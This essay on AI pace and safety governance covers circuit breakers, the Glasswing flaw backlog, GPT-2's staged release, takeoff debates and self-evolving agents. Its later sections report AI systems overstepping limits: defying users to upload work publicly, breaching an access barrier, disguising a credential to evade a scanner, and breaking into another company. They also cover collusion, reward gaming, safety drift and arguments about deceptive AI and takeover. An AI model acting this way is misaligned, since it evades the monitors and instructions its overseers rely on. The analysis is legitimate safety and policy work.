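In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission later traced the start to an automated program that sold about $4.1 billion of futures contracts when traders were already nervous. At 2:45 in the afternoon, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the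 contracts' price began to recover, but many shares kept falling for several more minutes.

The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and it did not settle the matter. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash. But the exchange had decided in advance what kind of price movement should stop trading, so its software was able to pause the futures market on the day without a diagnosis or a meeting.

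Regulators then extended the principle before they had finished their inquiry. The existing circuit breaker for the whole market had not operated because it required a fall of 10 percent. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a five-minute pause for individual shares whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with price bands and lowered the threshold for the whole market to 7 percent. Low thresholds can also disrupt trading, as on 24 August 2015, when the newer rules caused nearly 1,300 halts and made some investment funds harder to price.

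OpenAI's security team also acted before anyone fully understood the problem, on 5 July, and the agents were communicating again within three days. During a pause of a few seconds in a market, people who think a price is absurdly low can place orders, and their orders correct it. Nothing comparable had corrected the agents when OpenAI resumed its tests, and they went back to tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. In such a case, a quick stop helps only if nobody restarts the system until someone understands what went wrong.

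Markets also have the advantage that a price is a single number that everyone can see and that changes immediately when something goes wrong. Autonomous agents rarely offer such a clear trigger, as the count of solved problems at the DeepMind conference illustrates. An organisation can still agree in advance on cruder triggers, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet. If OpenAI had had a firm rule like this in late May, it could have stopped the tests at the first sighting, even if no one recognised its full significance.

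Agreement takes much longer when it requires a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something of enormous strategic importance in the several years that Congress can take to act. He notes that models could hardly program four years before the essay, but by the time he wrote it they produced most of the new software at the leading AI developers. He worries that the early policy responses are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He also thinks that laws often move slowly for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

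Disagreement accounts for only part of this delay. According to Amodei, in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know exactly what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main risks, an example of Collingridge's dilemma. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53 in 2025, to make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents. Such laws do little to stop a dangerous system directly, but they let people outside the company notice problems earlier and give legislators evidence for the next law.

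Amodei now wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. Passing such a law could take years, but the long debate would happen before an emergency. Once the law existed, an agency could act on a particular model without asking Congress again, much as an exchange can pause trading without holding a vote. The plan's weakness is that legislators would have to choose the tests and the limits of the power before they knew which danger would matter most. Amodei would confine the power to four areas of risk, partly to prevent arbitrary use, so a danger outside those areas might still require new legislation.

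Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He gave no calculation, and as the head of an AI company he has a commercial stake in which rules governments adopt. Still, anyone who finds the estimate even roughly plausible should not count on a law that Congress has yet to draft. Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of the models so that safety work can keep up.

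### Fixing what people already know about

In software security, people have noticed a problem, understand it and mostly agree on what to do, yet still respond slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that within weeks the main constraint had shifted from finding flaws to how quickly people could verify, report and repair them.

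The figures from May show backlogs in checking, reporting and fixing flaws. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. People, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers. The maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

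Those were early figures, and some fixes were bound to come later. People who find a flaw generally keep it private for 90 days so that others can repair it, and most of the reports were still within that period. By November, the 90 days had passed for anything reported in the spring or early summer. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed out of 37,966 in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

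*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, besides the 217 repaired flaws, another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers and not marked as fixed. On these numbers, maintainers had repaired about 4 percent of the flaws they knew about. This is a fairer and more useful measure than dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings, which gives about half a percent, because maintainers had not received most of those findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and some misreads Anthropic's figures. It also points out that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

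The number of confirmed repairs has since risen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (30 November 2026) reports confirmed repairs for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12 percent, so most of the known flaws apparently remained open. Maintainers may have done a burst of work during the month between the two counts, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising unannounced fixes.

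Anthropic had meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The totals are not directly comparable, because an "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program. But Anthropic's May report also suggests that companies repair their own code faster than open-source flaws are repaired. Businesses that used a publicly available Claude model to scan their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. A company can decide that a flaw in its own code matters and assign an employee to repair it, while an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source software has to persuade a volunteer who has other reports to deal with.

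The delay seems to have caused limited damage over the past seven months. VulnCheck had identified 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. But Anthropic expects other developers to have similar models soon, and attackers could then find the same flaws themselves. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days before it discloses serious flaws. According to its May report, such a flaw takes two weeks on average to repair. At that pace, a maintainer repairing them one at a time would finish about two before the deadline.

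### How much progress fits into a review

When systems change faster, more change happens during a review of fixed length. METR estimates that progress is now about twice as fast as before, so a 90-day review spans about as much progress as 180 days did at the old rate. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, the equivalent is 117 to 270 days.

| Time people take | At 1.3 times the old pace | At twice | At three times |
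|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 117 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 2 years | 2.6 years | 4 years | 6 years |

Suppose a company adopted a 90-day review in early 2025 because it could accept three months of unexamined progress. To meet the same standard, it would have to finish the review in 69 days if progress were 1.3 times as fast, 45 days if it were twice as fast, and 30 days if it were three times as fast. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is equivalent to about five months of progress at the old pace if METR's central estimate is right.

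These figures assume that the new pace stays constant. If it keeps rising, the effect is much greater for long processes than for short ones. In a hypothetical case where progress starts at twice the old rate and the rate then doubles every year, a 90-day review would span about 196 days of progress at the old pace, compared with 180 if the rate stayed at double. A law that took two years would span nearly nine years of old-pace progress instead of four. Legislators working over several years therefore have to account for further acceleration, which managers setting review periods of a few months can mostly ignore.

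The calculation also depends on what the review is for. If a company freezes a finished model and waits 90 days before releasing it, the reviewers study the same model throughout, so faster progress elsewhere doesn't make their findings about it less accurate. Faster progress does matter when the findings have to guide decisions about later systems, or when the company uses newer models internally during the review. METR's ratio describes improvement on well-specified tasks at one company, and 180 days of such progress in 90 days does not necessarily double the risk.

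### Faster tools and AI reviewers

People can also try to learn faster by using AI. How much this helps depends on whether they face a single event or a steady stream of them.

If the four parts of responding to a single event follow one another, their times add up. Suppose a company needs 10 days to notice a problem, 40 to understand it, 30 to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out, for a total of 90 days. AI reviewers that made noticing and understanding ten times faster would cut the total to 45 days, exactly offsetting a doubling in the pace of progress. Even if noticing and understanding were instant, agreeing and acting would still take 40 days. If progress were three times as fast as before, those 40 days would bring as much of it as 120 days used to, which exceeds the original 90. Shortening the approval process would then help more than improving the reviewers.

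A stream of problems is different because the slowest stage limits how many get fixed. If a maintainer can repair ten flaws a month and receives twelve, the backlog grows by two a month. If a scanner raises the number received to a hundred a month, the backlog grows by ninety a month. After three months the maintainer has 270 unrepaired flaws, more than two years' work. The scanner may still be worth having if it ranks the flaws well, since the maintainer can then repair the ten worst each month, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to repair them all.

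A tool can even slow the later stages if people have to check its mistakes. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, but somebody still had to read all 34. Amodei expects a similar problem in medicine, where a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He argues that AI will overload this process if it produces many more candidates and the process stays the same.

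AI reviewers are most clearly useful when reading is the slow part of the work. OpenAI acknowledged that when it contacted Hugging Face about the July break-in, Hugging Face was already using open-source models to reconstruct the events. Hugging Face published its findings on 29 July, within two weeks of disclosing the breach. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, but it also had to explain how training had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The comparison is too uneven to measure how much time the models saved, but software can sort records like the 17,600 logged actions much faster than people can.

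It is less certain that an AI reviewer would have noticed the problem in time. After the incident, OpenAI used what its investigation had found to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour. It then used them to search past training and found that similar behaviour had been increasing. Because the monitors had already been improved, their success is weak evidence that they would have flagged the problem in June, and they may be no better at catching a kind of misconduct that nobody has yet seen.

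Frontier reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where automated monitors checked actions before the agents carried them out. No practical number of employees could read all of those actions as they happened, so review at that scale has to be automatic. People can instead test the monitors, read samples of the actions they allow and investigate the ones they block. Judging whether the monitors are reliable may take people weeks, even though each automated check takes moments.

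An AI reviewer that can only send warnings still depends on someone to read them, as the agents' complaints did at the DeepMind conference. People who receive many false warnings may also stop taking them seriously. Giving the reviewer power to stop the work removes the wait for someone to read a warning, but every false alarm can then interrupt the work. The organisation then has to decide which warnings should stop an agent, how many mistaken stops it will accept and who may restart the work. Those decisions may take weeks, so the organisation needs to make them before the agents start work.

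## Testing whether a slower change would teach people anything

Slowing a change gives people more time, but they learn from it only if they have something to observe and can use what they find. Anyone deciding how fast an autonomous system should change can check much of this in advance. This is worth doing because a delay that teaches nobody anything still has drawbacks, and it may make people feel safer than they are.

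### Why a slow takeoff might teach more

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety research suffers from nearsightedness. Nobody could tell what form advanced AI would take, so specific work might not help with the problem people eventually faced. A slow takeoff would ease this difficulty, bring more people into the work, and give them time to build on one another's results instead of all working at once.

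They also expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up, so that many developers would have advanced systems. This would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one and make the world less sensitive to the failure of any one system. They were unsure whether such a world would be better overall.

A slower change can also be harder to learn from. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider AI modelled on the brain, which would probably be much harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer internal structure. Because it is opaque, it might also be worse at improving itself, and they suggest that people should perhaps prefer it for that reason. This is awkward for anyone who wants a slow takeoff in order to learn, because people would have more time but understand less of what they saw. They also advise safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoff, even if policymakers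 push for a slow one, because extra work is worth more in a scenario where less work will be done overall.

All of this assumes that people will have a cruder version of the dangerous system to study. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that somebody will probably make one first, because it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still transform the economy and military power, and Christiano expected it to arrive years before the most capable kind.

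One objection is that chimpanzee brains are fairly similar to human brains, yet only humans build rockets. A small improvement might likewise make an AI suddenly far more useful. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so a partial ability would probably show up in products. Others suspect that AI research lacks one crucial idea and will jump ahead when somebody finds it. Christiano said he knew of no past case in which such a discovery had a large economic impact, and that even one would change his view a bit.

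Christiano seems to have become less confident in a slow takeoff. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that in a recent conversation he gave it only a 40 percent chance by his own definition, which is based on doublings of world output. This is second-hand, and a takeoff that narrowly missed the definition could still produce plenty of weaker systems first. But the estimate suggests that people should not count on a long interval. Even in 2018, Christiano warned that the world would change so quickly during those few years that people could easily fail to use them if they hadn't prepared.

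### Four conditions for learning

People learn something useful from a slower change if its effects are visible at small scale, the lessons apply to the next system, someone can act on them, and the change can still be reversed.

Small-scale use is likely to miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one session out of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such failure. A 95 percent chance requires about 30,000 sessions, which takes 300 days at 100 sessions a day or 30 days at 1,000. A company that limits the number of users as a precaution therefore has to run the trial for longer to learn as much. A trial of any size will miss a failure that happens only in conditions the trial leaves out, such as jobs that run for days.

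Lessons carry over best when the next system resembles the last one. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that learning from releases works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He doubts that OpenAI can always do this, because some of its systems might differ significantly from earlier ones. A slow schedule alone doesn't ensure that successive models are similar. If a company releases one model every two years, each may be so different that experience with the last one is of little use.

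Somebody also needs the authority and resources to respond, which may include stopping. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Mowshowitz supports releasing models step by step for now, with proper precautions, but thinks this works only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop. If a company would release the next model whatever it found, its observations could still improve the safeguards, but they could not affect the most important decision, which is whether to release the model at all.

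Whether people can reverse a change depends less on its speed than on how they get access to the system. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not a file that people have already copied. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI first offered it through a hosted service and planned to release the model itself later, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the service opened. Substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the leak ended the controlled stage before researchers could do much of that work.

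### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that people learn from each how to handle the next. GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019, is an early and unusually well documented case. OpenAI withheld the full version because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

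OpenAI instead released four sizes of the model over nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The smallest, released in February, had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

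Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation and organised hate campaigns. They saw people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those who discussed it seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access for research. Researchers at one of these, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that the copies could produce ideologically consistent text.

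Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how convincing the model's different sizes were. People found hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. The figure was about 75 percent for the two larger versions, statistically similar to real articles from the *New York Times*. A follow-up study without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the two middle ones. This suggested that the full model would add little to the danger of the version people already had, which was useful evidence for the last decision.

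OpenAI also learned that the model's text was hard to detect. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August 2019, estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, when existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. By November, OpenAI's own detector reached about 95 percent on text from the full model. To see why this is too low, suppose a website has a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about 84 percent of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about 9 percent would be wrong.

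The nine months were less informative about misuse. Skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to observe, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The lack of visible misuse could mean that nobody capable wanted to misuse the model, that the staging gave defenders time to prepare, or that the misuse happened out of sight. Nobody can compare the outcome with what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

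Mowshowitz defends the staged release of GPT-2 as a way to test whether the model was harmful while OpenAI could still turn it off. OpenAI had that control only over the sizes it had not yet released, because it could not recall a model that people had downloaded. Withholding the full version was also becoming less effective, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

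OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, from June 2020 through an interface to its own servers, so it could see how customers used the model and cut off their access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misuse such as political disinformation, and had capped the length of the model's outputs because earlier propagandists wrote long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI corrected its mistaken guess through two years of actual use, which supports iterative deployment, but its work on GPT-2 had not been enough to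 prevent the mistake.

### What OpenAI later made of GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributes the company's cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019 to its belief at the time that AGI would arrive in a single leap. If that were so, the only way to practise would be to treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

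Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the GPT-2 decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. Nolan reports his reply that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which foreshadowed its current approach. He said none of its caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He also thought the new account would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before people could slow a release.

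Brundage is right that the 2019 release looks like iterative deployment, though according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began by withholding the full model and moved to what it called a staged release only in May. The motive is harder to establish, since OpenAI and Brundage disagree about what OpenAI's staff believed. His point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on the motive. If people treat a harmless outcome as proof that caution was unnecessary, every cautious release that goes well becomes an argument for being less careful next time.

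OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. Trager and others criticised it for giving little attention to theory and to staged deployment, in which a small group of testers uses a model before a wider release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, warned that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with it.

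### OpenAI's long-running model in 2026

Staged deployment inside a company avoids some of that exposure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During the internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

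In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached the barrier that was supposed to block outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then uploaded its work.

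In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran an evaluation. When a scanner blocked its use of a credential, the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that checked actions one at a time could miss the overall attempt.

OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it. It also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and reported several weeks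 later that it had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards since.

This is good evidence that use can reveal failures that tests miss. The failures depended on the model's persistence, so tests designed for models that gave up sooner were poorly suited to finding them. The case also comes closer than GPT-2 to meeting all four conditions. OpenAI could see the whole run, had the authority to stop, and could withdraw the model because staff were using it on the company's own systems.

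Even so, OpenAI could not undo everything, because other contestants had already seen the public submission, though OpenAI closed it quickly. Six successive record-breaking entries cited its method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing. The leak of a training technique did little harm, but a stolen password or a recipe for something dangerous would have been just as hard to take back.

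The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same kinds of failure. OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many actions the monitor missed. One action it classed as low severity was an unjustified, unsuccessful attempt to connect to other employees' computing resources. Some security teams might have rated that as more severe.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The account and the break-in may be consistent, since the account concerned one model in limited internal use, while the break-in came from tests of several models' hacking abilities. But what a company learns in one part of its work does not automatically protect the other parts.

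The case is weakest as evidence about more capable systems. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner as it did so. People therefore learned to handle a system that was persistent but not secretive. They might learn much less from a system that hid its intentions.

### The first system that people cannot correct

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this problem makes gradual learning unreliable where it matters most. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into a period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a later one when it could succeed at either if it tried. Developers have to align AI in the first period, meaning give it goals that are safe for people, and the alignment has to hold in the second.

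Their online supplement, which a commenter quotes under Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, illustrates this with a colleague called Bob. People considering making Bob dictator of their country might first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still overpower him and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over, but to know that the deception had worked, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and they could not fully test that theory in advance either.

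In Yudkowsky's view, gradual progress does not remove the difficulty. However slowly people approach the boundary, once they cross it they still have to rely on lessons they learned before crossing. In terms of the four conditions, those lessons may stop applying at the same point where people can no longer reverse the change.

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replies that there will be many Bobs. Developers will give each new generation somewhat more responsibility, as if Bob became an intern, then a manager, then the real mayor of a town. The argument works only if every generation hides its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see progressively larger failures. He accepts that they might explain those failures away, but they would then have missed every one of their many chances.

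Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), similarly argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will get more than one attempt. She thinks the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a sudden jump in ability, and that the book barely defends this assumption. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that a failed takeover attempt by an AI might provide useful information, but developers would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

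The disagreement is partly about how similar the two periods are. One commenter on Barak's post notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of setting doesn't always matter. Another replies that this change affects the AI's incentives, because it has much more reason to defect when it can expect to win. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to lie in wait for a later generation to act, since it would have to care only about taking over and also identify with its successors. Developers might unintentionally make this more likely if they correct only the failures they can see, because a model that conceals its failures would then pass.

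How much confidence this justifies is disputed. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill responds to the claim that present research is insufficient rather than irrelevant. He asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient, given that future researchers may have help from AI and extra time. A commenter asks in return why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough. Both questions are fair, but neither has a well-supported answer. A commenter on *The Problem* argues that even a three-year period with near-human AI would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover is likely. Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open.

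The events of 2026 fit Barak's expectation of visible failures fairly well. People saw agents cheat, escape their restrictions and break into another company's systems, and all of these failures could be corrected. These events don't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for failures by weaker systems. Their book uses the image of people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward and the top one explodes. Barak replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest this is the right picture, but someone partway up such a ladder would also have had only good experiences.

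The objection matters little for most decisions about pace. A manager deciding how quickly to extend a coding agent's permissions can usually revoke them, and next month's agent will probably face much the same incentives as this month's. But a regulator judging a system that might be able to resist correction should give much less weight to a good record from earlier systems, and should ask for evidence other than how the system behaves when it knows it could be stopped.

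### Dangers that arrive suddenly or build up

People also have to recognise when a lesson calls for action, and gradual change can make that harder. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, compares gradual dangers with those that have a clear deadline. Before the first nuclear test, scientists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Before the particle collider at CERN started up, others examined fears that it could cause a catastrophe. In both cases, somebody had to have an answer by the time of the detonation or the start-up.

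When a danger builds up slowly, no single moment clearly marks it. The analysis suggests that researchers would then be more likely to take each small step without carefully evaluating its risk. As AI became more capable without a disaster, people would also find it easier to dismiss concerns as alarmist. By contrast, the forum author guesses that people would halt a project with a clearly marked danger if they could understand the arguments for the danger and nobody could easily show that it was very unlikely.

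The two historical cases show that a clear threshold leads people to investigate. In both, the scientists concluded that the danger was negligible and went ahead, so the cases leave open whether they would have stopped if they had found a serious danger, as the author concedes. A sudden danger may also come without a clear threshold. In a fast takeoff, a small project might cross the threshold before anyone outside the project knew it was near.

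The same analysis still concludes that slow takeoff is probably safer. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem, and outsiders have more time to notice a dangerous project and impose controls. These advantages depend on competent institutions. People can get some of the benefits of a sudden change from a gradual one by deciding in advance when they must stop and investigate. OpenAI suspended access to its long-running model only after incidents had occurred. If harm builds up without an incident, a developer that waits for one will stop late or not at all.

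### Time that nobody uses

Even when all four conditions hold, people may not do the work. Several years passed between GPT-2 and the systems that most worried OpenAI's safety researchers, and the company promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of superhuman AI. Nolan reports, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept the promise. The team's two leaders left in 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on such risks had left.

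A commenter on Barak's post describes a cycle that could repeat. A company sees an early version of a problem but invests too little in fixing it. Eventually the problem interferes with the company's products, and by then it is no longer practical to stop using the model while research catches up. The company adopts a partial fix that makes failures rarer and harder to detect, then builds a more capable model. A slower schedule would add months to each cycle without changing the result.

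OpenAI's response to its long-running model is a partial counterexample, because the company paused access, changed the training and built a new monitor before restoring access. But OpenAI had an immediate reason to fix a model that its own staff wanted to use. Risks that affect outsiders or appear only years later create much less pressure. Someone who proposes a delay should therefore say what people will study, who will do it, what computing power and access they will have, and which findings would change the decision. Otherwise people may learn nothing from the delay, and it may still build up an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that allows a sudden jump when the delay ends.

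The timing of a delay also affects what people can learn from it. MacAskill leans slightly towards speeding up AI development now, though he says he often changes his mind, partly because society would take AI seriously earlier and have more time to invest in aligning the more powerful systems that come later. He also wants to slow the intelligence explosion itself. This fits what Cotton-Barratt and Ord say about nearsightedness, since a year spent with systems close to the dangerous ones should teach more than a year spent waiting for them. Acting on this argument is risky because nobody knows exactly when those systems will arrive, and a developer that speeds up now may find it hard to slow down later.

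## Detecting drift in a system and in the people who supervise it

An agent can drift by losing a safe habit over a series of updates that each passed their tests, and its supervisors can drift by becoming less attentive or less practised. A check on the latest change will usually miss both problems, because they show up only in comparison with a much earlier state.

### How self-modifying agents lose safe behaviour

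Many agents now change themselves between tasks, and researchers call them self-evolving. Such an agent may keep notes on past jobs and read them before the next one, write small programs (tools) for later use, rearrange the steps of its work, or produce data to train its model. Developers can test these agents before release, but the changes happen afterwards, and often nobody looks at them.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all four kinds of change. Memory produced one of the largest effects. They gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, three rounds of ordinary programming problems and let it save strategies for reuse. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With its own strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6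 percent. The model's parameters had not changed. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without checking whether it fits the new request.

A system can become less safe gradually or suddenly. Models that trained for 200 steps on tasks they had invented themselves became less safe fairly steadily, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well until round 60, when its behavior collapsed, so a supervisor who tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

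Inspecting the change itself may not help either. In another experiment, a search program ran for 20 rounds to improve the steps an agent followed when writing code. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new procedure looked harmless because it only produced three answers and combined them into one. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most harmful.

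Some of the other results show weakness more than drift. When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, 65.5 percent of the cases ended unsafely on average, but there were only 25 cases and no earlier rate to compare with. Agents also accepted more than 92 percent of the outside programs in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and they were poor at detecting such code from the start.

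In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) observed agents giving up a useful habit because of the rewards they received. The agents solved mathematical problems either with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 units from their reward, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because the tool deducted 0.5 units more, using it increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one. In each round the agents worked through easy problems and then faced hard ones, with a record of their past choices and rewards in the prompt.

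| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples of tool use | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards for tool use | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The agents learned a lesson that was right for the easy problems and wrongly applied it to the hard ones. Per hard problem, the reward-trained version saved about 0.2 units by using the tool less but lost about 0.7 through wrong answers. Both trained versions started out more accurate than the untrained one and finished less accurate, though the final gaps are small and accuracy fluctuated between rounds. Because the change came from the record in the prompt, deleting the record should largely undo it, but someone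 would first have to notice the decline.

The same researchers let eight agents play a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by a fifth; otherwise it shrank by a fifth. Collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough and mostly died out when it took six or eight. In one run where four were enough, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. So the outcome of the first few violations can largely decide whether a group keeps following a rule, at least over the three rounds of this experiment.

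Later studies have examined how long such losses last and how much self-modification adds to them. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents in a simulated household and on the web. The attack success rate rose sharply early on and stayed high, without returning to its original level in any model. Safety kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps, so an owner can't count on time alone to repair the damage.

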